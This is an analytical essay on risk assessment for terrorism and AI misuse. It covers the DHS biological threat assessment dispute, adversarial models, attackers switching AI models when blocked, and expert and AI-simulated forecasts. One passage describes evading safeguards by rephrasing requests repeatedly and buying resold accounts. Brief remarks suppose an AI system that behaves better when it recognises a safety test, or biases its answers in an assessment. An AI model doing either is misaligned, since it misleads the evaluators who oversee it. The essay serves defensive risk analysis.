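DHS accepted many of the committee's suggestions, including the advice to explore other models of terrorists' behavior, but objected to the conclusion that nobody should base decisions on the BTRA. In a reply to the committee's draft, DHS (2008) denied that the assessment had ignored intelligent adversaries. Before giving their probabilities, analysts from the intelligence agencies had discussed the terrorists' aims and how they made decisions, and had considered what damage they might do. Stephen Pollock, a committee member, had argued at a meeting in February 2007 that an analyst could combine all this into one number.

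The department's second argument was that the committee's preferred models wrongly assumed that terrorists know which choices will do the most harm. A biological attack involves many steps whose effects are hard to foresee. The US government had spent a decade modeling the consequences and could still not always predict them, so a terrorist group was unlikely to do better. A realistic model would need data on how much damage the terrorists *believe* each option would do, and DHS had none. The committee had declared data sources outside its scope.

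The two sides also disagreed about the mathematics. DHS admitted one mistake, in a formula for the number of repeated attacks, but said it had not affected the results. The BTRA divided each agent's risk by the total for all agents, so an error that changed every agent's risk in the same proportion canceled out. The committee also objected to dividing by the total, because it hid the size of the risks. DHS replied that White House officials had wanted relative risks. Officials can use relative risks to decide which agent to deal with first, but not how much to spend on biodefense.

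Ezell and colleagues turned the department's case into a general defense of PRA. They proposed that analysts estimate the probability of attack from current defenses and what they know of terrorists' motives and abilities, then estimate it again whenever the defenses change. For instance, equipment that protects airliners from shoulder-fired missiles might deter terrorists from using such missiles, and the second estimate would include that effect. They advised analysts to show officials both estimates, because it is nearly impossible to know whether terrorists have noticed a new defense. Ezell and colleagues saw "no fundamental difference" between this method and the way engineers estimate the chance of a failure under stated conditions.

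This procedure is sensible for a single countermeasure but impractical when officials have to choose among many. Ten possible measures can be combined in 1,024 ways, which is too many for a panel of experts to be asked what terrorists would do in each case. With a model that calculates the terrorists' response, analysts can at least attempt the comparison.

### When the ranking changes the risk

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, answered Ezell's group with examples small enough to check by hand. (Gerald Brown had served on the 2008 committee.)

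In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they will probably fail, and so chooses the third. The ranking is self-defeating because, whatever order the experts choose, the attacker will not carry out the attacks they call most likely.

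Another attacker does not know which attack would work and copies whichever one the defender's analysis rates as most likely to succeed. This ranking is self-fulfilling because the top-ranked attack is always the one that takes place, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate. The experts could have produced the same list for both attackers. The actual risk depends on the attacker's decision rule, which the formula of threat times vulnerability times consequence does not include.

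Even the vulnerability term depends on that rule. If the chance of a successful break-in varies from day to day, a burglar who waits for 90 percent odds will succeed more often than one who settles for 50 percent, even at the same building with the same locks.

The first two examples work only if the attacker knows the defender's results, which is a strong assumption. DHS classified the BTRA, and few terrorists can have known what probabilities its experts chose. If applied consistently, the argument would also rule out assigning a probability to any attack, since a clever enough opponent could always do the opposite of what the defender predicted. Brown and Cox therefore built their main example to work even if the defender's analysis stays secret.

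An attacker can carry out plan A or plan B, but not both. Both sides know at the start that A has a 30 percent chance of success and B has a 60 percent chance. With no defense, a successful attack kills a million people. The defender can spend the whole budget defending against one plan, which cuts the deaths from that plan to 100,000, or split it between the two, which cuts the deaths from either plan to 200,000. The attacker always picks the plan more likely to succeed.

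A conventional analysis predicts plan B and recommends concentrating on it. But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work. There is a 60 percent chance that it will, in which case the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker falls back on A, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. The expected number of lives saved is:

Defend only B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Split the defense: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

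Splitting saves 36,000 more lives, although the defender's experts made no mistake about either plan. They only left out what the attacker could learn.

Brown and Cox also give the attack probabilities for an attacker who can learn nothing useful and for one who can check both plans and prefers A if both would work. The expected deaths in the table follow from their figures.

| What the attacker can check | Chance of trying A | Chance of trying B | Chance of a successful attack | Expected deaths, defending only B | Expected deaths, splitting |
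|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.60 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

When a defender can't tell which row applies, all the probability estimates consistent with what the defender knows form an uncertainty set. Brown and Cox recommend the defense whose worst result across that set is least bad, which here is splitting.

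The paper also claims that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can check both plans, because only then might the attacker decide not to attack. Its own numbers contradict this. Attempts are rarer when the attacker can check both plans, but every attempt works, so the overall chance of a successful attack is 72 percent, compared with 60 percent when the attacker can check nothing.

Probabilities can still be useful against an adversary. In this example, a defender could estimate the chance that the attacker is able to check plan B, and use it to weight the average of the table's first two rows. Splitting is the better choice if that chance is above 62.5 percent. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker may learn, but they object to estimating the probability of attack without taking it into account.

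A long record of past attacks would not solve the problem either. In another of their examples, the defender has data on more than 2,000 attacks of two types but does not know that some attackers were much better trained than others.

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All, as the defender sees them | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

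Both groups of attackers succeed roughly twice as often with type B attacks as with type A. But the defender concludes from the bottom row that type A attacks are about four times as likely to succeed. Type A looks more dangerous only because the elite attackers have mostly used it, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox. If the defender strengthens defenses against type A and the attackers move to type B, each group's success rate will nearly double.

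Ezell replied that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. Even a careful analyst who has seen only the bottom row of the table can't work out the two rows above it.

Brown and Cox are right about that, but the same ignorance affects the models the committee wanted, because modeling an attacker's decision also requires knowing what the attacker knows. The choice between the two approaches then depends on which kind of missing knowledge distorts the results less.

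### Models in which the attacker chooses

Ezell and colleagues point out that an analyst can treat each side's choices either as decisions or as uncertain events. This gives four kinds of model, and in their view none is the correct one.

| | Defender's choices are uncertain events | Defender's choices are decisions |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker's choices are uncertain events** | Event tree, as in the BTRA | Decision tree for the defender |
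| **Attacker's choices are decisions** | Decision tree for the attacker | Game between the two |

The National Research Council's *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* (2008) proposes converting the BTRA into a decision tree for the attacker as the easiest repair. The tree keeps its chance events, such as whether the authorities intercept the plot, but at each stage where terrorists make a choice, the model selects the branch with the greatest expected damage. The analyst no longer has to estimate how likely terrorists are to pick each agent, but still needs probabilities for the chance events, a damage estimate for every path, and an assumption about what the terrorists want.

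This version also omits the stage that models how often terrorists attack, so it can show which attack a group would prefer but not how likely the group is to attack at all. An analyst who needs expected deaths per year has to get that figure from another source.

The committee answered the objection that terrorists may not want to maximize deaths by arguing that, if they have another goal, the defender will suffer no more deaths than the model predicts. That is true if the damage estimates are right, but the defender may still misspend its money. A government that spends its budget defending against the most lethal attack could leave itself open to a less lethal one that terrorists are far more likely to try.

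The second proposal was defender-attacker-defender optimization. The defender first chooses a set of investments so large that the attacker can't fail to see them. The attacker then picks the attack that does the most damage in spite of them. Finally, the defender limits the damage using whatever it bought at the start, so it can hand out a vaccine only if it has stockpiled one. If d is the defense, a the attack and m the response afterwards, the model solves

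min over d, max over a, min over m of: damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a, m)

The analyst must estimate the damage for every pairing of a defense with an attack and how much each response would help, and must know the budgets and technical limits of both sides. The committee said the BTRA's experts already received the same information about limits before giving their opinions. Brown and two colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School had adapted the method from military models in which the United States was the attacker, and had built more than a hundred prototypes since 2001.

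A simpler version with only the first two stages fits plans A and B. Suppose the attacker can check neither plan but can see the defenses and wants to kill as many people as possible. If the defender concentrates on B, the attacker switches to A and kills an expected 300,000 people (0.3 × 1 million). If the defender splits the budget, the attacker's best option is B, which kills an expected 120,000 (0.6 × 200,000). The conventional advice to defend only B therefore fails when the attacker can see the defenses, even if the attacker has learned nothing new about either plan.

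The committee called this approach very conservative and said that preparing for the worst attack was good management. DHS saw it as worst-case planning against terrorists who knew an implausible amount. Which description fits better depends on how much terrorists can learn about a particular defense. They can read about a national vaccine stockpile in the newspaper, but they may never learn about a new sensor in a subway station.

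The committee's third proposal, a game-theoretic model that let the consequences vary at random, was less developed. It could not yet choose among whole portfolios of defenses, and nobody knew how long a computer would need to solve a problem of realistic size.

Many games in economics assume that each side knows the other's aims and options. Adversarial risk analysis relaxes that assumption. Rios and Rios Insua apply it to defending against terrorists in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*. The analyst takes the defender's side and models the attacker's decision, assigning probabilities to what the defender can't see, such as what the attacker believes and wants. The analyst then works out what the attacker would choose in each case and combines the results into a probability for each attack.

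Suppose an arsonist will choose between the bus depot and a nearby warehouse, depending on which looks easier. The arsonist thinks an attempt on the warehouse has a 30 percent chance of success. The depot's owner doesn't know what chance the arsonist gives an attempt on the depot, but guesses it is between 20 and 60 percent, with every value equally likely. Three quarters of that range lies above 30 percent, so there is a 75 percent chance that the arsonist picks the depot. If new guards shifted the range to between 10 and 40 percent, that chance would fall to one third, and the chance that the arsonist picks the warehouse would rise from 25 to 67 percent.

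The calculation produced the probability of an attack on the depot, as the committee wanted, so nobody had to guess it directly, and it changed with the defenses. The range also describes what the arsonist believes, which addresses the department's point about perceived consequences. But the range itself was a guess, and adversarial risk analysis still relies on expert judgment about attackers' beliefs and aims. Intelligence analysts may know more about those than about the odds of a particular attack, though they will know neither for a group nobody has heard of.

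Red-team exercises can help fill such gaps. The National Research Council committee recommended them as a fairly cheap way to find what a model omits and to check the scenarios emphasized in the BTRA. They reveal weak points but don't show how to divide a budget among defenses.

Merrick and Parnell's *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods for Counterterrorism Risk* (2011) applied event trees, Bayesian networks, decision trees, game theory and combined methods to the same problem, screening shipping containers for radiological material, to compare their assumptions and results. In Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk*, Parnell said an earlier comparison had found that treating an adversary's decisions as uncertain hazards can change the ranking of risks and may understate them. DHS also ran a simpler analysis alongside the BTRA's event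 trees, scoring agents on several criteria, and found that it confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities.

All of these studies compare one model with another. They can show that the choice of method changes some rankings and hardly affects others, which is useful to someone deciding whether to pay for a more elaborate model. But none compares a model's predictions with what attackers later did, so they can't show which method is more accurate.

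### Safeguards that move attackers to another AI model

Most risk models of AI misuse resemble the BTRA here. They fix one path to harm and one set of defenses, then estimate how much an AI system improves the attacker's chances at each step. The cyberattack study that accompanied Murray and colleagues' method also allows for extra attackers and attempts. But a would-be attacker who meets a new safeguard can also switch to a different AI model instead of pressing on or giving up.

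Attackers who are blocked from using one tool may switch to another, which economists call substitution. Suppose 100 people a year attempt an attack. Ten percent would succeed with help from AI model X, 8 percent with model Y, and 5 percent without AI. At first they all use X. Its developer then adds safeguards that prevent all of them from using it for attacks. An assessor who considers only X will assume that the attackers continue without AI, and will predict that successful attacks fall from ten a year to five. If all the attackers switch to Y, the number falls only to eight.

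Substitution also makes uplift harder to measure, because the alternatives to a model can change. For example, model X without safeguards might add two successful attacks a year while model Y is open to everyone. If Y's developer withdraws it, X might add five, even though X hasn't changed. An uplift estimate therefore needs a date and a list of the alternatives the assessor assumed attackers could get.

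In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used the two obvious ways around a developer's safeguards (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The attackers paired automated tools with either cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or illicitly resold access to other models. Attackers who run an open model are free of the original developer's controls. Those who buy resold access still use the same commercial model, but they evade the developer's checks on who its customers are.

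The account does not prove that safeguards drove these attackers away from other models. Open models are cheap, and the attackers may have chosen them for that reason alone. The agency also said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind. For routine hacking, a second-best model may do nearly as well as the best. For a task that only the most capable models can help with, Y might be no better than having no AI. The safeguards on X would then have their full effect, at least until an open model caught up.

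Attackers can also do research on an AI model far more easily than on a physical target. The attacker in Brown and Cox's example had to find out whether plan B would work, while someone who wants to misuse a chatbot can rephrase a request until one version gets through. If a safeguard stops 99 percent of requests and tries are independent, a person who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer. Real tries are not independent, and one answer is seldom enough to do harm, but a test that measures only first attempts will still make the safeguard look much stronger than it is. If the developer closes an account after five suspicious requests, the chance falls to about 5 percent per account, but an attacker who can buy resold accounts can start again with a new one.

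Secrecy protects AI assessments less than it protected the BTRA. Developers publish their safety frameworks and many of their test results, so attackers could learn which model helps most with a task, or which activities a developer watches most closely. The examples of self-defeating and self-fulfilling rankings, which looked far-fetched for a classified assessment, are therefore more realistic for AI assessments. An AI system would itself be an adaptive adversary if it could recognize a safety test and behave better during it.

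Developers have records of how people try to misuse their models, a source of evidence that DHS lacked. These records have the same weakness as the defender's data in the example of elite and ordinary attackers. If the most skilled attackers run open models on their own computers, a developer will mostly see the less skilled ones, and misuse will look less dangerous than it is. The developer also usually can't see where people go after it bans them. The security agencies and companies that investigate attacks may find out which model the attacker used, so a realistic estimate of substitution needs their data as well as the developers' records.

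Some defenses work whichever model the attacker chooses. Brown and Cox wanted DHS to spend less effort guessing where terrorists would strike and more making infrastructure resilient to many kinds of disruption. The British agency said good security practice would prevent nearly all the cyberattacks it had seen, which supports similar advice for cybersecurity. Attackers may still move to organizations with weaker security, as the arsonist moved to the warehouse, but changing models will not help them against a target that has fixed its flaws.

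For safeguards on the AI model itself, an assessor with little data on substitution can make the estimate twice, first assuming that everyone the safeguard stops carries on without AI, then assuming that they all switch to the best model still available to them. In the example with X and Y, if the number of attempts stays the same, the safeguard prevents five successful attacks a year under the first assumption and two under the second. If preventing two attacks would be enough to justify the safeguard, the developer can go ahead without knowing how attackers choose. If preventing five would be enough but preventing two would not, the developer first needs to find out how many attackers would switch.

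## Eliciting probabilities from experts

No data set records what a terrorist group believes about a pathogen, or how many attackers would switch to another AI model. Assessors fill such gaps with expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probability estimates from people who know the field. It takes far more work than a questionnaire, mostly before and after the experts give their estimates.

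No procedure can extract knowledge that experts lack, which is why Brown and Cox object to asking them for the probability of an attack. But a good procedure can prevent some common errors, such as overconfidence and vague questions, and it leaves a record that outsiders can check.

### How a sound elicitation runs

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) uses the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see each other's answers and then revise their own.

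The organizers first choose the experts. For AI-enabled attacks, they need people who understand both the type of attack and what AI systems can do, but Jackson and colleagues report that such people are rare. The panel should also include people who disagree. Ten experts who trained in the same laboratory may all make the same mistake, and averaging their answers won't remove it.

The organizers then define each question precisely enough that two people would later agree on whether the event had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a large group called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a wave in which the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on June 10, 2026.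 Two days later, the US government ordered a halt to foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The order did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models. Someone who had seen the question summarized as "a restriction by 2030" would have thought the order settled it.

Another LEAP question asked what percentage of panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, but experts with different beliefs about those probabilities could give the same answer. An expert who was certain of moderate progress, but expected a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25 percent for "rapid". So would an expert who saw a 25 percent chance of rapid progress and expected everyone to judge the pace correctly. Readers of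 *Introducing LEAP* pointed this out, and the institute reworded the result.

Training comes next, because people who know a subject well may never have had to put probabilities on it. Murray and colleagues give their experts advice on forecasting and simple calibration exercises. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an expert is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20 percent chance will happen.

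Each expert then makes estimates alone, so that the first confident speaker doesn't sway the others. For every quantity, the expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies within the range. Murray and colleagues tie these questions to benchmark tasks. They might ask how likely a cybercrime group is to develop a certain piece of malware with an AI model that can reliably solve coding task X but none harder. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which shows how the risk would grow as models improve.

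After that, the experts discuss their answers, experienced forecasters probe their reasons, and everyone makes a second estimate. The discussion is meant to spread information, and the experts don't have to agree.

The result can depend heavily on how the organizers combine the experts' answers. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of attempted arson at the bus depot at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 10 percent. The median is 0.5 percent and the mean is about 2.4 percent. An attempt costs $460,000 on average, so the expected loss is $2,300 a year with the median and almost $11,000 with the mean. If each expert is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct probability, but the median is less sensitive to one careless answer. A reader needs both figures and the reason the fifth expert said 10 percent. If a former employee has threatened to burn the depot down, that fact is more useful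 than either average. The organizers should therefore record each expert's reasons and any dissent with the numbers.

To test one part of their process, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities, along with the rationales for those three, before sending all twelve to a cybersecurity expert for review. The reviewer objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but the test involved only one reviewer, and catching a planted error is easier than noticing that an honest estimate is half what it should be.

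A single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of skills. To save effort, Murray and colleagues don't ask how much AI would help with steps where attackers already succeed more than 85 percent of the time.

### How the department used its experts

The National Research Council committee found that DHS tried to get the best terrorism experts for its threat analyses of critical infrastructure. But other agencies had competing priorities, so the panel consisted of whoever was available. The committee called the process ad hoc.

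Turnover makes a panel less likely to settle into a shared bias, but newcomers need training and have to know what their predecessors assumed. The committee told DHS to document experts' assumptions about terrorists' intentions and abilities, test those assumptions, and track how often they proved correct. It also wanted DHS to record dissenting views and whether the dissenters had different information or had made different assumptions. Without such records, an agency can't learn which experts to trust. A new panel could also raise or lower a risk estimate even if the risk itself had not changed.

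The department's models also required thousands of estimates. An expert who spent two minutes on each of the 5,448 probabilities in the BTRA's full tree for one biological agent would need about 180 hours. Many branches ended early, but even a tenth of that work for each of the 28 agents would take one person about 500 hours in total. Nobody can carefully justify that many estimates, and if a small pool of borrowed experts divided them up, many would each rest on a single person's judgment.

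FEMA dealt with doubtful threat estimates by cutting the weight of threat in some grant formulas from 20 percent to 10 percent, so that priorities would depend less on assumptions about attackers. This limits the damage from a bad estimate, but it also halves the influence of a good one.

Earthquake modelers also rely on expert judgment. The committee noted that the parameters in the field's standard model come from historical data or from well-documented elicitations that follow standard protocols, and that researchers have studied the model's main limitations. The department's weakness was therefore more in how it used expert judgment than in its decision to use it.

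### Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

An agency that tracks its experts' accuracy can give more weight to the more accurate ones. Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed the best-known method for this. The organizers mix in test questions from the experts' field whose answers only the organizers know. For each question, an expert gives three values: a low one that the expert thinks has a 5 percent chance of being above the true answer, a middle one with a 50 percent chance, and a high one with a 95 percent chance.

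The three values create four intervals. Over many questions, 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the true answers should fall into them. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss these proportions by at least as much through bad luck:

Calibration score = P(χ² ≥ 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell into interval i, and pᵢ is the share that should have. The symbol χ² stands for a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom, a standard yardstick for such mismatches. Here are three invented experts who have each answered 20 questions:

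| Expert | Below the low value | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above the high value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Ben | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Carl | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Carl's ranges should have contained the true answer 90 percent of the time but did so only half the time. A second score, for information, is higher for narrower ranges, because a range from zero to a billion is seldom wrong but provides little information. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the expert's calibration falls below a cutoff. If Ben's information score is twice Ana's, his weight is slightly higher than hers (0.62 × 2 = 1.24, compared with 1). Carl's weight is practically zero however narrow his ranges are.

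Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the method in 2017 on 33 professional studies, using some of the test questions to set the weights and the rest to check the result. On a measure that combines calibration and information, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26 of the 33 studies. The gain came from narrower ranges, about half as wide in effect. Calibration on the remaining questions was somewhat worse than with equal weights. Robert Clemen had earlier found no clear advantage, but he held back only one question at a time, which Cooke considered unfair to the method.

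Performance weighting therefore seems worth using where good test questions exist. The test questions have to resemble the question of interest, and for rare catastrophes it is hard to know whether they do. An expert who accurately estimates last year's ransomware payments may have no special knowledge of a kind of attack that has never happened.

### Forecasts of political and conflict events

Brown and Cox doubted that experts could predict attackers' behavior even in more ordinary cases. They cited Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, which drew on forecasts he had collected from 284 experts over about two decades. In their summary, expert probabilities for what other nations, combatants and political leaders will do "tend to be slightly less useful than purely random guesses".

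Barry Ezell, who had defended the department's methods, replied that Brown and Cox had offered no proof that this applied to US intelligence analysts. He pointed to a military program for predicting crises whose standard was 80 percent accuracy. Brown and Cox answered with an evaluation of that program, which found that a naive model could come close to the standard mostly by predicting that current conditions would continue. Such a model looks accurate because conflicts seldom start or stop, but it misses every start and stop. Terrorism forecasts have the same problem. A forecaster who predicts every day that a given port won't be attacked will almost always be right, but the forecasts won't help the people guarding it.

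Later evidence is more favorable to forecasters. Tetlock has stressed that his experts did better than chance on questions about the coming year, and that their accuracy approached chance for events three to five years away. He also helped run a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored, and its organizers called the most accurate participants superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites research that they stayed accurate over several years, which would be unlikely by luck alone. The closest test of Ezell's claim is a 2014 study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts in Canadian intelligence reports, which found that the analysts were well calibrated and, if anything, underconfident.

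Brown and Cox were therefore wrong to dismiss expert forecasts of political events in general. But the successful forecasts were mostly of familiar kinds of events over fairly short periods, and the forecasters got frequent feedback. Forecasters would have none of these advantages in predicting a new type of attack by an unknown group.

### Estimates of severe AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute has run several of the largest elicitations on severe AI risk. In 2022 it held a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters made forecasts about threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. In its study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic, first under current conditions and then assuming AI had gained certain abilities. Luca Righetti (2025),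 in *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, made his own estimate of a similar risk and compared it with the answers of six experts and five superforecasters. Their medians were similar, but they were very uncertain.

Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The LEAP wave of May and June 2026 asked about catastrophes under different rates of AI progress, including a slow scenario in which AI is a capable assistant by 2030 and a rapid one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

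| Source | Event | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Experts 12%, superforecasters 2.1% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, biological risk | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, per year | Experts 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test |
| Righetti | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker, per year | His own estimate: 0.15%, or 1.0% if AI enables many more science graduates to make a virus |
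| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, in 2028 | All forecasters 0.3% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP 2026 | AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Experts 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP 2026 | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, general public 35% |

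The median forecasts of biological risk are close to each other, but individual forecasts vary widely. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of the forecasters put the chance of an outbreak in 2028 at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more. Those figures correspond to one such outbreak every 20,000 years and one every 100 years. In the LEAP surveys, about half of the variation in forecasts comes from disagreement between experts.

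Experts in the biological risk study also estimated how safeguards would change the risk. The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of a group of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The comparison may be more reliable than either figure, because an expert who exaggerates the danger will tend to exaggerate it in both cases.

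Experts may not stand by a conditional estimate once the condition is met. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists on the troubleshooting test by April 2025, so by the study's own figures the estimate should have risen to around 1.5 percent. But Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters later that year, and the median was still 0.3 percent. Different people answered, and the event was slightly different, but the result suggests that experts may find an ability more alarming while it is hypothetical than once a model has it. An official who had planned to act when a model matched the virologists would want to know which reaction was mistaken.

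Some surveys are hard to interpret because of how they define harm. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, 272 experts in a study from MIT judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to become catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A computer failure that caused losses that large but killed nobody would qualify, so these figures are weak evidence about the chance of mass death.

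### How forecasts of AI have turned out

The 2022 tournament is the best check on such forecasts so far. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the predictions. Forecasters underestimated progress on all four of the AI tests below.

| Result that AI achieved | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
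|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four failures reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected, so they are not independent. But later forecasts erred in the same direction. Most participants in the biological risk study had expected AI to match the top virologists only after 2030. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a skilled person needs. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI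 Timelines* (2026) reports that before the survey closed, a new model had already reached 3.1 hours.

Forecasters made the opposite error when predicting how much AI would help people in a laboratory. In the trial that Parry and colleagues asked about, 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025. The median forecaster expected 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group to complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 percent and 5.2 percent. Only about five people in the internet group and four in the AI group succeeded, too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction, but the forecast of 27 percent was clearly too high.

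Forecasters have tended to underestimate how well AI does on tests, but in the one trial available they overestimated how much it helped people do something difficult. An assessor therefore shouldn't correct for past errors by raising every AI forecast.

Superforecasters did worse than experts on the AI tests but better in the laboratory trial, where they predicted 8 and 16 percent and the virologists, who did worst, predicted 30 and 40 percent. One explanation for both results is that superforecasters tend to expect little change, which makes them more accurate when little changes and less accurate when a technology advances quickly. Neither result therefore shows which group to ask about AI. Across all the tournament's settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one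 that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still did not beat extending the trend.

The correlations between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks were also all close to zero. This is a serious obstacle to applying Cooke's method to catastrophic AI risk, because giving more weight to the accurate forecasters would hardly change the answer. Parry and colleagues found a small effect for outbreaks. Their 15 most accurate forecasters had a median of 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for everyone. The two medians differ by less than a factor of two, while the middle half of all answers covered a factor of 200.

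After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their answers to questions about future trials became more alike. But they had also seen each other's forecasts, so some of the agreement may have come from imitation.

### Language models as simulated experts

Human experts are scarce and slow, so some researchers use language models instead. Murray and colleagues first have a model analyze a benchmark task and describe what an AI system able to solve it could do in a real attack. The model then sets a plausible range, checks itself for over- and underconfidence, and gives an estimate with reasons. They repeat this with the model playing five invented characters, such as a specialist in simulated attacks with experience at large companies, and average the answers.

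The model's estimates behave sensibly in several respects. They rise with the difficulty of the task the AI system can solve, and they move in the right direction when attackers or defenders are stronger. Estimated uplift differed by no more than 3.6 percentage points between two benchmarks of similar skills. The trends and reasons also closely matched those of one of the two groups of human experts, but the groups disagreed, so this match does not show that the model's estimates are right. For the size of the harm, the model estimated much less uplift than the human experts did from AI systems that had mastered one set of hacking puzzles.

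Jackson and colleagues call the correlations with human answers promising but say nobody has yet shown that the estimates are accurate in absolute terms. Other studies they review found that different models disagree, and that models give better estimates on well-documented subjects, which by definition exclude rare catastrophes.

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), an overview of 11 analyses, also reports that top human forecasters still beat individual AI forecasters at predicting real events as of May 2026, although the AI forecasters were improving. Most claims that the two were equal came from tests on questions whose answers were already public, so the answers may have been in the models' training data.

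Using more characters does little to solve the problem, because they all come from the same model. If the errors of n estimates have a correlation of r with each other, averaging them is worth as much as averaging this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the errors of characters played by one model have a correlation of 0.8, five characters are equivalent to 1.19 independent experts and fifty are equivalent to 1.24. Five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 are equivalent to 2.3. These correlations are invented, but the formula shows why a second model from another developer, or one more human, may add more than dozens of characters.

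Asking AI models to estimate AI risk is also circular. A model that misjudges what AI systems can do will make the same mistake about every step of an attack, and perhaps about the safeguards too. Jackson and colleagues also warn that more capable models might recognize what an assessment is for and bias their answers. An assessor can reduce both dangers by using models from several developers, hiding which system the estimate concerns, and including questions that a laboratory trial will soon answer. For now, simulated experts are most useful for drafting estimates and finding the few that affect the result most, so that people can spend their time on those.

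### What to demand before trusting an elicited number

A reader should first ask for the exact question and the date of the answers. The survey for the Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* opened on April 30, 2026, just after Anthropic announced a powerful new model, and closed on July 15, just before an AI agent broke into another organization's systems. The same people might have answered differently a few weeks earlier or later.

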